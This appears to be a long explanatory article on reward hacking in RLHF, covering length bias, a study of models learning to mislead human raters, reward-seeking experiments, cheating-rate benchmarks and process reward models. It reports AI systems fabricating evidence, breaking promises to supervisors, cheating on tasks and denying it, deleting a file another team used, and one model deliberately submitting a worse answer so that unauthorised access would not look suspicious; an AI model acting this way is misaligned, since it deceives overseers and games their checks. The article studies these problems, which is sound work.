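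These results show that a model's reward can rise and its win rate can be good even when the reward contains no information about correctness. The models are small and date from 2023, and the results don't show that current RLHF improves only length.

### Why reward models rely on easy cues

The labels in these datasets favoured length only mildly. In WebGPT, the longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons. Yet when the reward model scored several answers to one prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. In the worked example the same correlation is 0.45, and raising it to 0.72 would require weighting length slightly more than quality.

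This problem is an instance of *shortcut learning*, which *DynaCF* (2026) defines as reliance on correlations that predict the labels in the training data but don't match the intended task. Length is an especially convenient shortcut. To check the tenant's notice period, a model has to find the right clause and compare it with the reply, but it can count paragraphs without reading the lease. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a standard reward model reuses the internal representation of a language model, which may already encode length and style. The new output layer would then only have to put weight on them.

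Singhal and colleagues tracked how a reward model scored individual pairs of answers during training. For most pairs, the two scores stayed close together, so the model had apparently learned little from them. Where the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, and most of the model's confident mistakes came from favouring longer answers. A minority of easy pairs may therefore have shaped the reward model more than the many pairs that required judging content.

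*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how limited preference data can fail to distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives, a problem known as *underspecification*. This could be why the string of clause numbers in the tenant example scores highly. If only correct replies cited clauses, a reward for citing clauses would fit the labels as well as a reward for correctness. A few comparisons in which the wrong reply also cites a clause would distinguish the two rewards.

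*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises an analysis that traces a reward model's reliance on a surface feature to the average bias towards that feature in the labels and the feature's correlation with quality. Because of this correlation, a reward model can therefore pick up a shortcut even from unbiased raters. One countermeasure is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the feature. If a long and a short answer tie, giving the long one a higher score increases the training loss.

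A reward model can end up with stronger biases than its raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that surface features such as length and jargon had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models, but −0.12 with those of people. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can produce these features more easily than it can improve its underlying reasoning, so optimisation tends to find them first.

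### What the KL penalty and early stopping can do

In the worked example, a developer who sets β to 0.25 stops at the peak. Quality has risen by 4 points, but the extra length takes away 2, leaving a net gain of 2. With an unbiased reward, the same KL divergence of 10 would have produced a gain of about 4.5. A well-chosen penalty therefore prevents the collapse but still loses more than half of the available gain. The developer also has to find the peak with some measure other than the proxy reward, which is still rising there.

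Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not they used a penalty. The penalty only made the gold score settle sooner, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average WebGPT answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but the model won only 45% of comparisons with the one trained under the normal penalty. On RLCD, the stronger penalty didn't shorten the answers.

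Staying close to the starting model can fail even when the raters have no bias. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, in which a good answer appears in many comparisons and a poor one in very few. If the poor answer is one point worse, a Bradley-Terry rater still prefers it 27% of the time, so it may win its only comparison by luck. Several methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, then give the poor answer far too much probability. In this example, the policy has a chance of roughly 10% or more of losing over 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparisons need not come from the starting model, so staying near that model doesn't keep the policy near answers that appear in many comparisons.

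The penalty also slows useful learning. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that some developers, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have stopped using the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues consider this risky when a reward model or an AI judge supplies the score.

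Ackermann and colleagues' alternative starts from the idea that many exploits are sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot. They penalise steep gradients during training, which steers the policy towards flatter regions. In one experiment, a small model learned school mathematics from an AI judge that knew the correct answers. Under ordinary training, the model eventually fooled the judge, and its real accuracy collapsed just as the gradients grew. With the penalty, accuracy kept improving. They don't show that the method avoids regions that are flat but wrong, which a bias that adds a little reward for every extra sentence probably creates.

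### What length correction can do

A more direct remedy is to remove the feature from the reward. In the worked example, subtracting 0.5s leaves a reward for quality alone, and the true reward then rises without a peak. Singhal and colleagues tried something similar on real data by balancing their comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the average answer shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the model won 57% of comparisons with the one trained on unbalanced data. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, and on RLCD its scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

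When a length penalty was also subtracted during training, the reward did not rise at all on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD the answers became shorter, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with the one trained without the penalty.

Removing one feature can also make another grow. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a recent reward model, with and without a length penalty, and repeated each run four times. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

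The covariance rule may explain this. Caveats take up words, so confident answers tend to be shorter, and a reward that penalises length favours confidence indirectly. Lamparth and colleagues likewise argue that penalising length discourages hedging. Some of the loss in accuracy may occur simply because a shorter answer leaves less room to work out a reply.

Corrections can also overshoot. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to many prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those had a stronger bias than before. Policy training compares an answer only with others to the same prompt, so the pooled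 figure made the correction look better than it was.

Shapira and colleagues derived a narrower correction for sycophancy, which subtracts just enough reward from agreement with false beliefs to keep the policy from agreeing with them more often than the starting model did. They proved that the correction otherwise changes the policy as little as possible, but they did not test it in training. To use it, developers would need a detector that recognises both the false belief and the agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

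All of these corrections require someone to identify the feature first. Yang and colleagues, who propose separating relevant from irrelevant information inside the reward model, point out that developers can hardly anticipate every pattern a policy might exploit. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can always tell a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true reward of every answer is known. None of the 30 published works on corrections they examined reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two different starting policies, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. These measurements could still miss a bias in some other feature.

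## Do models learn to convince their raters instead of doing the task?

The experiments on overoptimisation described so far mostly used programs in place of people, so they reveal little about whether a policy trained on a flawed reward also gets better at fooling people. If it does, developers who read the outputs may think the policy has improved when it hasn't.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 45 human evaluators. They separated the same three levels of reward as in the tenant example, with correctness as the true reward. They looked for *unintended sophistry*, their term for when training makes outputs more convincing without making them more correct, although nobody asked the model to mislead. "Convincing" here describes the effect on the reader and doesn't imply that the model intends to persuade.

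### Two tasks with known answers

One task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already settled the correct answers. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice.

They tried two reward models on this task: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and a general one trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

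The other task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. There weren't enough human judgments of such programs to train a reward model, so the researchers first ran a pilot study of how people check them. The evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, about 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers.

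The researchers based a reward on this habit. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that most of the starting model's programs passed. This reward later had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). Actual correctness, measured by the full set of tests, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

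Wen and colleagues then used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for QuALITY and DeepSeek-Coder for APPS. To judge the QuALITY answers, they hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. After a trial round, the researchers dropped recruits who were careless or agreed blindly, and they paid the rest more for correct verdicts. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

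### What the evaluators accepted

The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset. Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly improved.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
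| Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

If correctness stayed the same, these figures imply that practically all the extra approval on APPS went to wrong programs. Accepting another wrong output raises both the approval rate and the raters' error rate, while accepting another correct one raises approval and lowers the error rate. Half the sum of the two changes is therefore the increase in the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted. For APPS this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, which is roughly the whole rise in approval.

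With the task-specific reward on QuALITY, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted by evaluators rose by about 11 percentage points, while the share that were correct and accepted fell by about 5. The evaluators became worse at recognising both wrong and correct answers, and their error rate of 58.5% was higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Most evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible individuals can't explain the result. The evaluators also put in at least as much effort. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes in both conditions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

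Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less than it had under the imitation rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the effect.

### How wrong outputs passed inspection

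On QuALITY, the model already invented evidence before training, but evaluators often found that evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. Sometimes the model began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its quotations were better chosen and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics. The evaluator agreed with the answer, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

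On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators struggled to follow them and had to rely on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the official ones. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

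The policy trained only on two easy official tests per problem, yet its wrong programs also passed new tests that the evaluators wrote. This flaw was inherited, since the reward was modelled on the raters and had the same flaw as their judgements.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the APPS model's internal activations, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had been almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

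### What the reward model and the policy could not see

Three researchers trying to build on the experiment later found serious problems in its code. In the QuALITY task, the reward model scored each argument without access to the story, so it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones and could reward an argument only for sounding right. An appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

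The policy didn't get enough of the story either, because the code cut its copy to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text was enough to determine the answer, it answered no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o may have been wrong in some cases, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full stories.

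In the tenant example, this would be like giving the chatbot only the first page of the lease and having someone who has never seen the lease rate its reply. Training can't teach the chatbot what clause 14 says, but it can make the reply sound better. The critics' rerun of the original experiment is consistent with this. Accuracy stayed around chance, and each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

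The critics then gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They had the policy reason before answering and gave the reward model clearer instructions. With these changes, training against a general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

The critics fixed the problem in only one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward. The study also used no human evaluators, so it didn't measure how convincing the remaining wrong answers were to people. A policy can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more misleading.

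The critics also changed several things at once. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy again stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Access to the full story therefore seems to account for most of the gain in accuracy. The decline disappeared for another reason, which could be the newer model or the new instructions. The critics did not test these explanations separately, and each run took about three days on eight high-end GPUs.

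Wen and colleagues replied that they had built flaws into the reward on purpose, but had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that raters with limited time can't check every claim against a long document, so a reward model without the document represents a realistic kind of supervision. They added that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs.

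### What survives the criticism

The reply is only partly convincing for QuALITY. Raters often skip the source, but the evaluators in this study had the passage and rejected more than half of the wrong answers before training. Even a hurried look gave them information that the reward model never had. Giving the policy a shortened copy is harder to defend, because it doesn't represent any limit on the raters and it prevented the policy from finding most of the correct answers.

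The QuALITY experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It does show that training can make wrong answers more persuasive when the reward doesn't track correctness and the model usually can't find the correct answer. The effect carried over to people who could consult the passage, and the criticism doesn't invalidate their judgements. Similar conditions could arise in practice when a user asks about a document that neither the model nor the rater has.

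The APPS result holds up better, despite some faults in the experiment. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Even the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The two-test reward contained information about correctness and was based on how the raters worked.

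This is one experiment with ten evaluators, and the rise in their errors barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its reward was also two fixed tests, which is cruder than a model trained on thousands of verdicts. It is good evidence that optimising against a rater's habit can produce work that fools the rater, but the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

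In Wen and colleagues' study, training made the model more likely to write programs that passed two easy tests, which doesn't require the model to know that it has raters. A more capable model could instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied this possibility in July 2026.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model during training, a scorer during a test or a monitor during use. A model that has learned to skip every difficult test out of habit is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking unless beliefs about a grader guide its behaviour.

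Ordinary tests can't easily measure whether a model has learned to convince its raters instead of doing the task. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a model that follows the developers' wishes behave identically. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a conflict between the grader's preferences and the developers' wishes. They can try to do this by stating the grader's preference in the prompt, but this method is unreliable because a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise the test. In one such trial, GPT-5.5 concluded that it was being tested and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

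Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured

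gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers double quotes

A positive gap means that the model's output favors the grader's preferences over the opposing authority's. The opposing authority matters because a model that learns only about the grader's preferences may attribute them to everyone else. In early experiments without an opposing authority, the method couldn't identify whose preferences a model had learned to satisfy.

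Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this mainly to that version's weaker training and the original model's preference for the grader.

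They then examined four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less when those three authorities conflicted with one another, so they had not simply become more responsive to every authority. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some others, including longer agentic ones.

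Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task no matter what and leaders who demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

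| Belief about the grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so it already behaved much as if the grader rewarded finishing. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed the same pattern. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and broke its promise.

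Reward hacking and reward-seeking may also reinforce each other. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to alter the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured this model's preference for the grader on one feature of coding style and found an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

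All the evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, at stages without safety training and mostly on short tasks. Training on invented documents could also change more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, but neither explained the trend. The study shows that a model's honesty can come to depend heavily on its beliefs about what will earn a reward. Because the grader in the documents was a program, the study doesn't show that o3 learned to exploit the habits of human raters.

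### Cheating rates in late 2026

One might expect reward-seeking to make newer models cheat more, since developers train them with more reinforcement learning. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. It counted attempts to reach the goal by breaking the rules, such as searching the internet for published solutions or attacking systems outside the task. All five models cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*).

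In December, the AI security company Gray Swan published much lower rates for the newest models from the same two developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

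| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same results. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places.

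*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered the results on 6 December under the line "The end of reward hacking?". The ranking doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because it compares developers with one another. A low score for a company's newest model doesn't show how much its older models cheated. The July rates don't provide that comparison either, because the UK institute used different tasks and a different definition of cheating.

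At least one model from 2025 already had a low rate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. It recorded no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, while the highest rate was 13.9%, for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The differences between developers in both benchmarks still suggest that training choices affect these rates a great deal.

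The wording of a task can also change how a model behaves. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra, probably a version before 6.2, had to play chess against a strong program. When the instructions described an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, and Astra did not use the engine in any of five attempts.

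Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted the engine as part of its ability. If so, some of the apparent cheating would be a misunderstanding, although Astra's failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse. A low rate across 25 scenarios may partly reflect how clearly those scenarios state their rules.

### Why less cheating and more reward-seeking can coexist

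A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour would change if it believed something else earned the reward. Its cheating rate only measures what it does under particular conditions, so a model that expects graders to punish cheating can become more reward-seeking while cheating less.

If the o3 checkpoints were tested only when they believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint would rank as more honest than the early one. But when they held the opposite belief, the late checkpoint broke its promise more than twice as often as the early one.

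Agents in groups also cheat more when cheating seems likely to pass. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Later, on a new problem with no record of other agents' work, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

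Beliefs about the grader can't explain all of this behaviour. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which an agent concerned only with passing should have avoided. Some may have just imitated the example. Vaid's results still show that a model that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often when working with others.

Training against cheating can also reduce detected cheating more than undetected cheating. Developers often use a monitor during training and subtract reward when it detects cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that this favours cheats that the monitor misses. If an honest solution earns 0.6 on average, a detected cheat earns 0 and an undetected one earns 1, training will make the undetected cheat more likely than the honest solution. The measured rate of cheating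 could therefore fall while the actual rate rises.

Hu and colleagues propose confining what the model learns from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheats the monitor missed, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

Evaluators have few reliable ways to find what a monitor misses. In the UK tests, neither asking the models about their behaviour nor reading their written reasoning revealed all the cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

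The low rates in December may still be accurate. Gray Swan tested finished products that had gone through safety training, while the o3 checkpoints had not. That training may have made the newest models more honest for the right reasons. The best available hint about recent models comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, summarised by Højmark and colleagues. During training, the model increasingly reasoned about graders without writing this down, and suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Its successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

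To find out whether such a low rate depends on the model's beliefs about the grader, researchers would have to give two copies of the finished model opposite beliefs and repeat the cheating test on both. If the rate stayed low in both, developers would have more reason to expect honest work when nobody checks it.

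## What changes when steps are rewarded instead of results?

The reward models described so far mostly score a finished reply, while a process reward scores the steps that lead to it. To answer the tenant's question, a chatbot might quote clause 14, work out the notice period from it and then state the answer. A rater would mark each step as right or wrong.

The term "process-based reward" has two meanings. In research on mathematics, it is usually a measure of whether a step is correct, with the score supplied by a process reward model (PRM). In some research on AI safety, it is an overseer's approval of an action, with a rule that later results never count towards that action's reward.

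### Why smaller units might help

A single line of arithmetic takes seconds to check, so a rater has less need of shortcuts such as length and tone.

Labelling each step also shows where the error is. If a rater only marks a ten-step solution as wrong, the reward model has to infer which step caused the problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) points out that this is worst on hard problems, where most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so one more "wrong" label adds little information.

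Judging steps also removes the reward for reaching a right answer by bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, picked for being bad. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. It correctly found six masks a day, but then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. A program that checks only the final answer would give this full marks.

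All this assumes that a rater can judge the steps separately. Suppose clause 15 of the lease overrides clause 14 for tenants who have stayed less than a year. A reply to one of these tenants could quote clause 14 accurately, draw the obvious conclusion and still be wrong. A rater who looked at one step at a time might approve every step.

### Building a process reward model

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A 70-billion-parameter language model wrote solutions with one step per line. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it.

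An annotator's single mark labels every step before it "correct", and the marked step and every later step "incorrect". If an annotator marks the fourth of six steps, the solution yields three labels of each kind. Removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. The researchers then trained a language model to predict the label after each step.

For comparison, they trained an *outcome reward model* (ORM). It also makes a prediction after each step, but its training labels, which a program can produce, record only whether the final answer was right.

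Developers can use either model to choose among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues had the policy write 96 solutions to each problem and added up the scores of solutions with the same final answer. They chose the answer with the highest total, then the highest-scoring solution that gave it.

They also used the PRM for reinforcement learning. The policy generated 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM picked the best one, and the policy continued from there until it reached an answer or had written 15 steps. The researchers trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions, then repeated the cycle.

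### Turning step scores into one score

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores, and the rule can change the result a great deal. Suppose a PRM gives four steps the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.95:

| Rule | Score for the solution |
|---|---|
| Last step | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.24 |

The last-step rule ignores the probable mistake in the third step, which is a serious fault if each score concerns only its own step. Under the labels that Uesato and colleagues used, a high score should mean "no mistake so far", so scores should stay low after an error. A jump from 0.30 back to 0.95 would then mean that the PRM's scores were inconsistent.

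Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the product of its step scores, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. This gives a slight advantage to solutions with fewer steps. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, while twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, although the longer solution would rank higher if solutions were scored by their minimum step score. The choice made little difference in their main test, where solutions selected by the product were right 78.2% of the time and those selected by the minimum 77.6%.

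### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error on GSM8K. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. To measure trace error, annotators checked 200 correctly answered solutions per model.

Some of their models started from a prompt with five examples. Others first learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset, which the researchers count as a form of process supervision.

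| Starting point | Reinforcement learning | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions | Final answer | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
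| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The final-answer errors are all within four percentage points of each other. Trace error, the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning, differs much more, at 12.4% for the model in the first row and 3.8% for the one in the last. A developer who looked only at final answers would have missed most of this difference.

Those two models differ in their starting point, their training reward and the model that selected their answers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of step labels alone. The model in the fifth row also trained on final answers, but it began with human solutions, and its trace error was 3.7%. This suggests that the starting point mattered most.

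The trace error rates are also rough, because two annotators often disagreed. The rates are 2.1% and 0.5% if we count only the mistakes that both marked, and 22.8% and 7.1% if we count every mistake that either marked.

The result in the sixth row is awkward for process supervision. A policy trained against the ORM reached a trace error of 3.4%, no worse than the one trained against the PRM, although no annotator had marked steps for the ORM. The ORM was trained to predict whether the final answer was correct, but it had largely learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer internally.

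They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so a right answer usually means the steps were right too. When the outcome is a user's satisfaction, a manipulative step may increase it, and an outcome reward model (ORM) could learn to favour such steps.

### Labelling the convincing mistakes

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with far more labels and harder problems. They used the MATH dataset, which contains competition-style questions, and models based on GPT-4. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

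The researchers mostly selected "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly but which ended in a wrong answer. An obvious mistake teaches a reward model little, but the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling them was likely to correct something. In the main phase they did this ten times, retraining the PRM between rounds. Only 13% of the solutions from this phase ended in a correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct. This method is close to adversarial relabelling, applied to solutions that the model happened to generate.

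To test the PRM, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and had it select one per problem. Its selection was right for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions, and the PRM's lead over both grew as the number of solutions increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the PRM's accuracy did not fall as solutions were added, but the ORM's fell slightly because it rated some wrong solutions too highly.

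The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which came out after GPT-4's training data was collected. With 100 solutions per question, it chose a correct one 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the majority vote. On the calculus questions, the ORM did worse than the vote (68.9% against 80.0%), while the PRM reached 86.7%.

The large PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions, so these results don't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM supplied the labels instead of humans. Small reward models trained on the same solutions did clearly better with step labels than with outcome labels, whatever the amount of data. Selecting convincing wrong answers for labelling made each label about 2.6 times as useful as selecting solutions at random, though this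 was measured only with simulated labels. When the researchers also retrained the selecting model between rounds, training became unstable for reasons they could not find.

These findings needn't contradict the near tie on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues had almost 50 times as many labelled solutions, and their smaller experiment suggests that a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels. They also never trained a policy against the PRM, so their results show that it can pick good solutions from a fixed set, but not what happens when a policy is trained to score well on it.

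Neither experiment tested whether rewarding steps protects against hurried labelling. The annotators for GSM8K had a reference solution. OpenAI's labellers knew the correct final answer, and each had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before starting. Even so, the PRM missed subtle errors. In one problem, two people swap balls between bags, and the solution counted 5 favourable outcomes instead of 10. The PRM accepted that sentence, which was plausible by itself.

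### Step labels without people

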